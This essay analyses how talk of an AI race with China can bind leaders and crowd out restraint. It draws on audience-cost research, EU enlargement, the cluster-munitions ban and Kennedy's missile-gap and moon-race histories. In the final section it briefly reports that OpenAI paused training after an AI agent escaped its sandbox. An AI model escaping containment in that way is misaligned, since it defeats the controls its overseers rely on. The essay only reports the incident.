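The experiments and the histories conflict less than this argument suggests. People do seem to judge a leader more harshly for an empty threat when it is pointed out to them. In a real crisis they have many other things to judge the leader on, so the effect is hard to see. Consistent with this, when Kertzer and several colleagues reran well-known survey experiments with more background detail in the scenarios, the effects shrank.

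A leader must decide whether to back down before he knows how the public will react, so his decision depends on the penalty he expects. Kertzer and another group of colleagues compared surveys of 4,381 American foreign policy professionals with surveys of 11,581 members of the public, and found that the professionals systematically overestimated how inward-looking the public was. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison for AI, but a president could easily stay in a race to avoid a backlash that would never have come.

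### Leaders who do not face elections

The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocracies can generate audience costs too, although Fearon's argument seems to favour democracies, where voters can remove a leader who embarrasses them. In many autocracies, senior party figures or generals can remove a leader for making an empty threat, provided they can coordinate. Foreign governments must also be able to see this risk to the leader for it to make his threats more credible. Weeks checked her argument against records of military disputes and found that democracies were no better at generating audience costs than most autocracies.

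China has a party elite of this kind, although foreigners find it very hard to tell whether it could turn on Xi Jinping. But the wider public needs a free press to find out whether its leader's foreign policy has failed, as Potter and Baum (2010) point out in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*. A Chinese citizen who hears that the country is ahead in AI has few ways to check.

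In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe report two survey experiments on Chinese opinion about the country's territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had first made an explicit threat to use force, so something like an audience cost exists in China too. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government never carried out. They also approved more of restraint when the government said it was biding its time for later success. A Chinese leader who talks tough in general terms may therefore gain support without losing it later by failing to act.

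Binding yourself in public is only useful if the other side notices, and Snyder and Borghard found little sign that authoritarian leaders did. Nasser watched film of an anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square and decided he did not need to go into hiding. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Kennedy not to worry about the embarrassment of leaving Berlin, since American prestige would not be involved. If Beijing also overlooks American domestic politics, a president who vows to win the AI race makes it harder for himself to stop and does not make China any more likely to give way.

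### What changes when the contest is over AI

Fearon's model applies only to commitments that the public can catch a leader breaking. "We will win" fits poorly, because a president could slow down and still say he was winning. Snyder and Borghard also note that research on audience costs deals with specific threats made during a crisis, and usually leaves out general commitments made long before one. Most talk of an AI race is general. The evidence from China and from Kennedy's warning suggests that leaders can usually avoid being held to such statements.

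Trump's September remark about not putting on brakes, however, is more precise than a promise to win. It is also much easier to hold against him, because a signed cap on training would plainly be a brake. If AI leaders are building up audience costs, they are doing so through statements like this one, so a cautious adviser would want fewer of them.

A military crisis also forces a decision, because when the deadline passes the troops either go in or stay put. An AI race has no such deadline. It continues by default through thousands of decisions about chips, power stations and training runs, most of them made by companies, so there is no particular day when a reporter can ask why the president backed down. It therefore isn't obvious that $t$ in the formula is increasing at all, and the public may be no more attached to the race in its fifth year than in its first.

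In Fearon's model, a leader who passes the lock-in point has no further choice, because an attack cannot be taken back. An AI race has no deadline, so a leader can still quit in any later month. But this also tempts him to put off an embarrassing announcement until his term ends. His successor, who may never have made the promise, could then stop with less political damage.

The cost of carrying on, $c$, is the hardest quantity to apply to an AI race. Leaders know roughly what a war would involve, but estimates of the harm an AI race could do range from almost nothing to human extinction. In the earlier example, with $a = 2$ and $s = 0$, a leader who puts $c$ at 2 locks in after one month, and one who puts it at 20 locks in after ten. A leader can also revise his estimate. Suppose that in month 5 he thinks $c$ is 6. Quitting would cost him 10, so he stays in. If a serious accident then convinces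 him that $c$ is 20, quitting becomes the better choice again. A race can therefore unlock, unlike a war that has already begun, although it might take a disaster.

The remaining term, $s$, is the loss from giving up the thing in dispute. Fearon took it as fixed before the crisis starts, but the race narrative is mostly a claim about $s$. If a president persuades his voters that second place would be a disaster, and $s$ in their eyes rises from 2 to 7, then with $c = 6$, from the first day, stopping looks worse than carrying on, even if he has never promised anything and $a$ is zero. His words would still bind him, but the public would be punishing him for acting against what he taught them to believe.

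## How race arguments crowd out the case for restraint

Frank Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) explains how an argument bound reluctant governments to accept the European Union's eastward enlargement. They had never promised to admit any country, and their voters would not have punished them for refusing, since public support for enlargement was low and falling.

### How the opponents of enlargement ran out of replies

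In the early 1990s the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, had twelve members. Only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early commitment to admit the new democracies to the east. Schimmelfennig calls these three the drivers and the others the brakemen. The brakemen had solid reasons. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland would have to share their generous European subsidies with poorer newcomers. France feared that the newcomers would side with Germany.

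The applicants could not force the Community to admit them. Most of them did 40 to 65 percent of their trade with the Community, while its members did on average no more than 5 percent of their trade outside the Community with the applicants. In December 1991 the first applicants signed trade agreements that described membership as their own goal but not the Community's. Judging by bargaining power alone, one would have expected the applicants to get no closer to membership than that.

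Instead, the applicants and the members that favored enlargement used the reluctant members' own words against them. Since the 1950s the Community had described itself as open to all the free peoples of Europe, a promise that required nothing of it while half the continent was under communist rule. Margaret Thatcher now pointed out that members could not call these countries part of Europe and then say the club was too exclusive for them. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, mocked governments that made "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposed trade concessions on Monday.

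A leader who opposed enlargement could reject the principle, discredit the people invoking it, or deny that it supported their demand. Rejecting it meant disowning the basis of his own country's membership. Discrediting the supporters of enlargement worked to some extent against Britain, which seemed to want a larger Community in order to weaken it. But Germany wanted closer union as well as enlargement, and nobody could plausibly question the motives of Václav Havel, the dissident who had become the Czech president. Opponents could also say, correctly, that the applicants were not ready, but the supporters were only asking for a commitment to admit them once they were.

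Each concession made the next one harder to refuse. In 1991 France signed treaties supporting Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland in their hopes of joining the European Community, but still blocked a commitment by the whole Community. Hungary's prime minister promptly said in public that he trusted the French president's word. In June 1993 the member states agreed that the associated countries would join, and in March 1998 they opened detailed negotiations with five of them.

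Schimmelfennig thinks the brakemen never changed their minds and only stopped objecting aloud, so his main evidence is their silence. In 1992 the Commission wrote about eventual membership almost as if everyone had agreed to it. The member governments barely discussed the document, though they haggled hard over minor trade concessions. Perhaps they thought membership was too far off to be worth a fight, and Schimmelfennig accepts that the distance made consenting easier. But distance doesn't explain why they kept consenting as the date approached and nobody had settled who would pay.

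### When there is no acceptable reply

Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson built a general model of this kind of trap in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007). A claimant and an opponent argue in front of a public whose approval both need. The claimant describes the situation and draws a conclusion about what to do. The opponent can dispute either the description or the conclusion. If the public would reject both objections, he has to give in, whatever he privately thinks. Krebs and Jackson call this rhetorical coercion.

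The main example is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men serve in the army. Druze leaders argued that citizens who help defend the country deserve equal treatment. Jewish politicians had long tied citizenship to military service, so they had trouble answering and made concessions. Most other Arab citizens did not serve, so they could not use the argument.

The model applies only when the opponent cares what the audience thinks and the audience accepts only a limited stock of arguments. Otherwise, the opponent can still refuse. *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, describes how Volodymyr Zelenskyy used the drivers' method after Ukraine applied to join the EU five days into Russia's full-scale invasion. Many governments found him hard to refuse. But Viktor Orbán, as Hungary's prime minister, openly opposed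 Ukraine's membership because the audience he needed was in Hungary and did not mind.

### The race argument against AI rules

Announcing a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025, Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". His argument has the two parts that Krebs and Jackson describe, a claim that the country is in a race with China and a conclusion that its rules should therefore be light.

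Democrats mostly disputed the second part. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, they said well-designed guardrails would help the United States lead. Sam Altman told the hearing he wanted sensible regulation "that does not slow us down".

This reply concedes a great deal. A senator who accepts that the country must win a race can still defend a safety test by saying that it takes little time or that customers will trust a tested product. She cannot defend a pause this way, because a pause is meant to take time. So the race argument leaves room for rules in general but very little for steps that would slow development.

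The race argument's first big test in Congress was a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, which the House passed on 22 May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. OpenAI had already told the government that state rules could weaken national security, and Google had asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.

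On 1 July the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the final push against it, argued that the states had to be able to protect their citizens until Congress passed protections of its own. She could make this case without denying that there was a race, because American voters care about children's safety and states' rights as well as about China. On this issue, opponents had enough other acceptable arguments that talk of a race did not crowd out the case for restraint.

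The White House kept using the race argument. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. The order said that the country was in a race with adversaries and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. A president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, so this was weaker than the measure the Senate had rejected.

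Chinese officials have relaxed rules too, though selectively. A 2023 draft regulation on generative AI would have required every service to get a licence before launching. The final version dropped that requirement, along with an unrealistic demand that all output be accurate. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, argues that Beijing's leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But the regulators kept the security assessments and the requirement that AI output uphold "core socialist values". To compete with America, officials were apparently willing to drop rules the Communist Party could do without, but not rules that protect its control over speech.

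### Restrictions that a racer can defend

American policy in 2026 did not consistently follow the race argument. On 2 June Trump signed an order that asked AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order credited the industry's success to light regulation and stated that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing.

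Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the ban on 30 June. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group sceptical of both AI safety arguments and race arguments, complained that the administration was wavering between the two.

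The episode is good evidence against a strong version of the entrapment claim. The administration had said that rules would make the US lose the race, yet it took a step that kept two leading American models off the market for more than two weeks, despite its recent promise about licensing.

Still, someone who wants to win the race can easily defend a ban on foreign users, since it keeps American technology away from rivals. Early government access is also easy to defend if the purpose is to find out what a model could do in a cyberattack. Neither measure required a company to train its next model more slowly.

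A louder challenge came on 26 July, when 1,324 employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic also signed. Unlike Schimmelfennig's brakemen, who went quiet, these employees publicly asked for the means to slow down.

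The reaction shows how the trap might work on companies. The Internet Governance Project objected that pacing would need China's cooperation, and called this incoherent with Anthropic's wish to deny China advanced chips and its accusations that Chinese firms stole from it. It quoted Anthropic's earlier position to discredit its present one, as Delors had done to the brakemen.

Dario Amodei is open to the same charge. In 2023 he told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". That argument did not stop him from calling in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. The two positions only partly contradict each other, because he could now favour a slowdown that includes China while still opposing one that doesn't.

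### When the sellers believe the story

In the enlargement case, the trapped governments knew what they wanted but could not say it. Telling a story about a threat can also change what the people who tell it want. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder compared Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States to explain why great powers had so often expanded until they damaged themselves. He traced the damage to a belief that expansion was the only way to be safe.

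Snyder thinks this belief began as a sales pitch. Some groups wanted colonies, others a military build-up, and others less dependence on foreign trade. They supported one another's programmes and told the public that national survival required all of them. Politicians who had to hold the coalition together repeated the story. Often the people who had spread it came to believe it, as did much of the public, an effect known as *blowback*. Blowback made leaders slow to notice that expansion was producing enemies, and in several cases it hastened the fall of the elites who had promoted the policy.

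Snyder gives an extreme example of such reasoning from 1898, when a handful of French explorers reached Fashoda, a remote outpost on the upper Nile. British leaders feared that France would somehow dam the river, ruining Egypt's economy and causing a revolt. They feared the revolt would make Britain lose the Suez Canal and cut its navy off from India, leading to a mutiny there and finally to the collapse of the British economy. Even the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, usually a sceptic, accepted this. None of these steps holds up under scrutiny, but Britain and France nearly went to war over them.

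The boldest version of the AI race story argues, through a series of steps, that a lead of a few months would end in permanent domination. This may be true, but each step needs its own evidence. An official who has repeated the conclusion for years may have stopped checking the steps, as some American politicians seem to have done with the supposed Soviet missile lead of the late 1950s.

A coalition of AI developers, chipmakers, defence officials and politicians from both parties also supports the AI race story, but it is divided. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. More than 100 companies signed it, arguing that openness was vital to American leadership. Meanwhile, executives from Anthropic and OpenAI were privately warning officials that Chinese firms were copying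 American models to catch up.

Both camps appealed to the American lead, but they wanted different things from the government. The coalitions Snyder describes lasted because each member got some of the policies it wanted. If chipmakers want to sell what developers want to withhold, no single set of policies will satisfy both, and a president can side with one part of the coalition against another. It will be harder for him to oppose the whole coalition, as a real slowdown might require.

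### Whether the argument is only an excuse

The race argument may change very little. Companies and Trump dislike regulation, and citing China lets them say so in patriotic terms. If that is all the argument does, they would resist the same rules without mentioning China.

A good deal of evidence fits this explanation. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg prepared to testify to the Senate about privacy, his notes said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Breaking up Facebook had nothing to do with advanced AI, but the same argument is used against AI regulation. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later spent over $85 million on a lobbying group whose adverts called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*.

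The history of nuclear power also suggests that rivalry does not force governments to give up safety. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that a supposed arms race with China now serves to justify lower safety standards for military AI. They contrast this with a Cold War proposal by Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had helped develop the Hiroshima bomb, that nuclear power should never expose people to more risk than they accept in daily life. He put that risk at about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr was writing about power stations, which were not the object of the arms race, so the comparison with military AI is loose. But it does show that a country in an arms race can still state how much risk it will accept.

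Some people claim to have seen the race argument change minds. The technology investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI start talking about beating the Chinese when he brings up China. If he is right, the argument moves officials who did not already want the policy it supports, but he is describing the success of his own lobbying. The journalist Shakeel Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works". That is a reasonable guess, but lobbyists can be wrong about what works.

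Few experiments have tested how race arguments affect support for restraint. In a 2018 survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning, then showed some of them an argument for staying ahead and others a warning about the dangers of racing. People who read the warning preferred cooperating with China to investing more in military AI. Americans in general tended to agree with both policies, which suggests that they saw no conflict between them. Everyone in the survey read that a race was beginning, so the results cannot show how hearing about a race affects opinion. No published experiment seems to test whether people turn against a rule or treaty when a politician claims, as Cruz did, that it would help China win.

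The excuse explanation and the entrapment explanation can also both be true, at different times. Schimmelfennig's account applies whether or not the speaker was sincere. France praised European unity when doing so required little of it, and was later bound by those speeches. A company that brings up China this year only to avoid a testing rule could have its words quoted against it in five years, when it wants everybody to slow down.

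To show that race arguments have crowded out the case for restraint, we would need evidence of a leader who wanted to slow down but kept quiet because of them. The memoirs of Hubert Védrine, an adviser to French President François Mitterrand, provide this kind of evidence about enlargement. They report that Mitterrand felt morally awkward resisting the pressure for it. No comparable account has appeared of a president or minister dealing with AI.

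### Using the trap for restraint

Campaigners have used the same mechanism to get weapons banned. Margarita Petrova's *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016) explains how Britain went from obstructing a ban on cluster munitions to championing it. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode on landing go on killing civilians for years. Britain had used them in Kosovo and Iraq and wanted to keep them.

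British officials tried to limit what followed from the humanitarian argument rather than reject it. They distinguished "dumb" cluster munitions from "smart" ones that destroy themselves if they fail to explode. In March 2007 the government withdrew its dumb weapons and kept a type called the M85. Its case now depended on the factual claim that the M85 left very few unexploded bombs behind. Researchers who examined the places in southern Lebanon where Israel had used the M85 in 2006 found far more unexploded bombs than the claimed failure rate of about 1 percent would allow.

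The negotiators also drafted the treaty's definition so that states had to argue for an exemption to keep a weapon, and campaigners no longer had to prove the case against each type. In May 2008, during the final talks in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown agreed to give up the M85 as well.

Besides being shamed, Britain was enticed by the credit it could earn by leading. This is the "praising" in the title of Petrova (2019), *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, which reexamines how such norms spread early on. Britain also got a clause that allows members to fight alongside allies who have not joined, which reduced the military disadvantages of signing.

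A government that opposes only "onerous" AI rules is in a position a little like Britain's in 2007. It has accepted that some rules are fine, so its case rests on how burdensome a particular rule would be. If a trial shows that an inspection takes two days and reveals no trade secrets, the government needs a new objection. Campaigners have much less to challenge when a leader says that the race must go on whatever the danger.

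The weapons bans also show that the method tends to fail with major military powers. The United States, Russia and China all opposed the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Völkerrechtsblog's *Dissecting the Debate on Cluster Munitions* (2023) recounts that the cluster munitions ban had 111 ratifications by July 2023, when the Biden administration announced that it would send the weapons to Ukraine. Neither country had joined the ban.

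Campaigners got further with Washington on landmines. After years of small concessions to its critics, the Obama administration announced in 2014 that it would follow almost all of the ban, with an exception for the Korean peninsula. It never signed the treaty, and in 2020 the Trump administration dropped the policy.

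## Two Cold War races that leaders found hard to leave

John F. Kennedy argued in public for two races with the Soviet Union, one for nuclear missiles and one for the moon. His tapes, his officials' memos and declassified intelligence show that he later had doubts about both, so we can ask what kept him in them. Historians cannot yet read comparable records from a president in an AI race.

### The missile gap

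In the late 1950s many American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) while the United States had only a few dozen. They feared a surprise attack that would destroy most American bombers on the ground. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a public discussion among historians, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled that the same officials had first worried about Soviet bombers. When CIA economists worked out that Soviet factories could not be producing so many, worried analysts decided that the Soviets must be building missiles instead and kept the old forecast of 500.

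Kennedy raised the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and again in his 1960 presidential campaign. "We are losing the satellite missile race with the Soviet Union," he said, blaming complacency and budget cuts. The Eisenhower administration could not rebut him without revealing intelligence from its spy planes, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*.

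Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, briefed Kennedy on the gap in July 1960, as Day recounts in *Of myths and missiles*. This need not have changed Kennedy's mind, because the CIA itself then expected the Soviets to have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record that forecast and those of the armed services. By September 1961, with photographs from the first spy satellites available, the official numbers were far lower. The new ones come from the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961):

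| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The Soviet Union actually had four, according to Kaplan and the historian John Prados. The Air Force, which wanted money for more bombers and missiles, gave the highest figure each time.

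Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had reason to doubt the missile gap within a week of taking office. On 26 January 1961 military analysts told him that American forces could retaliate strongly even against threats "larger by far than any indicated by intelligence estimates", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. On 6 February he told reporters that any gap favoured the United States. He thought he was speaking off the record, according to dwkcommentaries' *Conflicting Opinions Regarding the Relative Strength of U.S. and Soviet Missiles, 1960-1962*.

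The Republicans were delighted, and Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported that their party newspaper called the missile gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign". Kennedy telephoned McNamara, who apologised but added that the United States could absorb a full Soviet attack and still destroy 100 Soviet cities. At a press conference on 8 February, Kennedy said it would be "premature to reach a judgment" on whether there was a gap.

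Kennedy had been told enough to know that his campaign claim was in doubt, and he did not say so. His biographer Richard Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, says he was lying. That may be too strong, because the CIA was still re-examining its estimate in May, and Kaplan thinks senior officials reached agreement only around March.

Later in 1961 the administration dropped the claim when the deputy defence secretary announced in a speech that the United States was ahead. On a panel at the Kennedy Library, the historian Tim Naftali said that the speech alarmed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and helped to bring on the Cuban missile crisis. Nobody on the panel described comparable damage to Kennedy at home. His campaign words therefore seem to have delayed an embarrassing admission by some months, until he had better intelligence to justify it.

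### Why the United States still built a thousand missiles

Building fewer missiles would have been the larger retreat. In September 1961, the month of the new estimate, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 900 Minuteman missiles in protected silos by mid-1967 and 1,000 a year later. It put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 ICBM launchers and described that force's growth as "deliberately paced, not a crash program".

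McNamara's memo relied on a list of targets. He wanted American forces to survive a Soviet attack and then hit bomber bases and missile sites as well as cities. For 1967 he estimated 1,350 to 2,200 targets, of which 400 to 1,100 were missile sites hardened against attack. The Soviets had no hardened sites yet, and he had no evidence that they were building any, but he thought it would be a logical next step for them.

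This reasoning only partly explains the number. McNamara also told Kennedy that if the Soviets built many more missiles than expected, the United States would find out in time to expand its own programme. He could have used the same argument to justify a smaller force. Carl Kaysen, who worked on the question in the White House, said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he and others there thought McNamara's figures were at least twice as high as they should have been. They favoured perhaps 500 or 600 land-based missiles.

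Kennedy had doubts too. According to Naftali, he asked McNamara why they had to buy so many missiles when the Soviets had fewer than expected. Naftali says the answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk a sudden Soviet programme that would leave the United States behind four years later.

The Air Force probably did more than Kennedy's speeches to keep the number of Minuteman missiles high. It wanted 2,300 in silos by 1967 and another 300 mobile ones. McNamara refused, arguing that the extra weapons would destroy very little more. Even so, 1,000 was a large force that looked modest beside the Air Force's request.

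The best record of the pressure dates from December 1963, just after Kennedy's death, when the budget director, Gordon, proposed slowing and trimming the programme. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, he listed the arguments he expected against this: nobody could be certain of Soviet strength, McNamara's plan already gave the Air Force far less than it had asked for, and it would be hard to win "Congressional and public acceptance" of the first military budget without a further build-up in strategic forces. He did not mention the 1960 campaign, but it was three years old by then, so his silence is only weak evidence about what had mattered in 1961.

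Berlin mattered more at the start. In 1961 the Soviets demanded that Western forces leave the city, and Kennedy called up military reserves. Naftali points out that the Soviets were not acting like a country that was behind, so a president who called their strength a bluff would have taken a serious political risk. But the Berlin crisis cannot explain why Gordon still expected resistance in late 1963. That March, American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviets were trying to match the number of American intercontinental weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963).

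Kennedy's campaign rhetoric also left him room to cut some weapons. In March 1961 he asked Congress to drop two squadrons of Titan missiles and reduce the B-70 bomber to a research project, and Congress agreed, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *March 28, 1961*. In the same request he asked for more Minuteman squadrons in silos, so he was proposing to replace some weapons with others rather than reduce the overall effort.

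In the notation used earlier, Kennedy's campaign may have raised $P_1$, but $P_0$ was already high. A president who had never mentioned a missile gap would still have faced the Air Force, a nervous Congress and Khrushchev's threats. In a later taped conversation, McNamara called the gap a myth that had done "great harm to the nation" and blamed people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy joked that he was one of the patriotic and misguided men who had spread it. Kaplan thinks Kennedy had believed in the gap as a candidate, so this was not the kind of blowback in which a politician comes to believe his own sales pitch.

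Naftali says that Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to spend less on conventional forces, and that he hid Soviet weakness by exaggerating how many missiles he had. The exaggeration encouraged the Americans to build more missiles, which left him further behind. Kaplan adds that the thousand American missiles may later have spurred the Soviets to catch up, although other historians think the Soviets would have done so anyway.

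### The race to the moon

Kennedy chose the moon race because he wanted a contest the United States could win. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961, and an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed soon afterwards. On 20 April Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, whether any space programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win", according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025). In his reply of 28 April, reproduced in a collection at The Black Vault, Johnson suggested a moon landing by 1966 or 1967.

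On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the moon "before this decade is out". This was much more precise than a promise to win a race, because it named a deadline and an event that the world would see.

On the day of his moon speech, Kennedy told advisers to draw up options for working with the Soviets, and in June 1961 he privately proposed a joint moon mission to Khrushchev in Vienna. Khrushchev reportedly refused, then said "Why not?", and finally insisted on disarmament first. The public didn't learn of the offer until September 1963, according to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*.

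By then Kennedy had more reasons to want a partner. Congress was unlikely to grant the $5.7 billion he had requested for NASA. The Gemini project, on which the moon landing depended, was more than a year late. He also wanted to build on that summer's treaty limiting nuclear tests. In July, after touring Soviet observatories, the British astronomer Bernard Lovell reported that the Soviets seemed to have postponed a manned moon landing.

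Reporters asked Kennedy whether the United States would continue its moon program if the Soviets dropped out of the race. According to Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, a history of a later joint mission, he said it should, because a moon flight would demonstrate "the capacity to dominate space". Two months later he was preparing to share the flight with the Soviets. On 18 September his adviser McGeorge Bundy told him, "If we cooperate, the pressure comes off." Bundy also suggested a way to make a retreat from the race look like a success. The White House could say that the American crash effort of 1961 and 1962 had made the Soviets ready to cooperate.

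Kennedy asked NASA's head, James Webb, whether he could stop the agency from undercutting the idea of a joint expedition to the moon. Webb said he could, and ordered NASA's centres not to comment. The White House did not prepare Congress in the same way. On 20 September Kennedy proposed the expedition to the UN General Assembly and asked why the first flight to the moon should be "a matter of national competition".

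### How Moscow and Congress replied

Soviet diplomats at the UN were pleased. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called the speech "very good" and "conciliatory", according to Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*. But Moscow made no official comment, and one Soviet paper treated the offer as a propaganda stunt. In late October Khrushchev appeared to withdraw from the moon race, but within two weeks he denied having done so and told the Americans that they were the ones who had said it.

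Khrushchev's son Sergei later wrote that his father had been receptive in private, and that the two of them agreed a joint mission would save money and protect Soviet prestige. This account is Sergei's recollection, and Soviet archives may still hold other evidence. If it is right, Khrushchev also kept quiet in public about a way out of the race that he found attractive.

A *New York Times* headline called the speech a "Retreat from Insistence That U.S. Reach Moon First". Kennedy had promised only that an American would land by 1970, which did not rule out landing with a Russian, but Congress had understood him to mean a race.

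On 23 September Olin Teague, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on manned flight, asked Kennedy whether he was abandoning the goal. The same day, Kennedy assured Albert Thomas, another Texan, who oversaw NASA's budget in the House, that cooperation was a reason to push ahead with the programme, not an excuse to slacken. "I'd just as soon attempt to cooperate with any rattlesnake in Texas," Teague told his staff.

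Engineers had a more practical objection. Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's centre for manned spacecraft, had said three days before the speech that joining American rockets to American spacecraft was hard enough. Alton Frye, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, agreed that truly combining the two countries' equipment would cost more in the long run and delay the landing until well into the 1970s. He thought the offer made sense only as diplomacy.

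On 10 October the House voted to bar NASA from landing on the moon with any communist country. The amendment, by Thomas Pelly, a Republican from Washington state, passed by 99 votes to 93 and then, on a second count, by 125 to 110 (Chicago Tribune, 1963). Albert Thomas, though a strong supporter of the moon programme, objected that it might intrude on foreign policy.

Congress later widened the ban to cover every country but reserved the power to lift it. *Public Law 88-215* (1963) bars NASA from spending the act's money on "participating in a manned lunar landing to be carried out jointly" with "any other country without consent of the Congress". The same law gave NASA $5.1 billion. Johnson signed it on 19 December, nearly four weeks after Kennedy's death.

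Johnson (1963), in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Independent Offices Appropriation Act*, called the restriction undesirable in principle but said it would have no practical effect, since no joint moon mission would happen that year. He was right that the law did not stop a mission, because the Soviets had not accepted one. Kennedy had kept trying after the House vote, ordering further work on space cooperation on 12 November. But the vote had shown the next president that reviving the offer could provoke opposition in Congress, which repeated the ban in later budgets.

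### What held Kennedy to the moon race

Some of the resistance came from vested interests. NASA had awarded the major contracts, and its centre for manned flight was in Houston, which gave Texan politicians a reason to protect the programme. Many members of Congress also distrusted the Soviets and would have opposed flying with them whatever Kennedy had said in 1961.

Kennedy had sold an enormously expensive programme as a way to beat the Soviets, so when he proposed to stop competing, its critics could ask why the country should pay so much for it. Thomas's subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget to $4.2 billion. Frye wrote early in 1964 that talk of cooperation may have weakened the case for the money.

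The reaction to Khrushchev's apparent withdrawal in October supports Frye. The Republican leader in the Senate, Everett Dirksen, said it gave opponents of the moon landing new arguments, according to The Press' *Moon Race Withdrawal Worries Congressmen* (1963). Teague feared that Khrushchev was trying to make the Americans drop their guard. Since it was the Soviets who seemed to have changed course, the two men could not have been objecting to Kennedy breaking his word and were responding instead to the purpose of the programme.

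Public statements did more to bind leaders in the moon race than in the missile case. Kennedy had created the moon race with a speech, and two years later he still found it hard to leave, even with a sympathetic NASA chief, a face-saving explanation and a rival who may have been willing. A minister who has defended every data centre by pointing to China would be in a similar position.

Kennedy's death then strengthened the promise by making the moon landing a memorial to him. Johnson had also recommended the landing himself in 1961. The programme still had critics, and in June 1964 the Senate rejected a 10 percent cut to it by only 42 votes to 38, as Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 414* records.

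The Soviet leadership did not approve its own manned Moon landing as a national priority until 3 August 1964, the space historian Asif Siddiqi told The Space Review. That was more than three years after Kennedy's speech to Congress and nearly a year after Kennedy had proposed ending the competition.

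## How AI companies bind themselves, and how they could slow down together

The head of an AI company can slow his own laboratory without a partner in Moscow or money from Congress, both of which Kennedy needed to turn the moon race into a joint mission. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where it was being trained. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

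So a company can stop, but its leaders usually say it cannot stay stopped while its rivals carry on. Their own public statements can make it even harder to stay stopped, though company leaders and presidents answer to different people for what they say.

### Who can punish a company

Shareholders in a listed company can sell on any weekday, while voters can punish a president's party only every couple of years. In late November Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two leading developers, put Anthropic's stock market value at about $1.2 trillion and the value of OpenAI, still privately held, at $1.25 trillion. Anthropic had committed $895 billion to computing power and OpenAI $750 billion, while their yearly revenues were running at roughly $81 billion and $70 billion, so each had promised to spend about eleven years of its current revenue.

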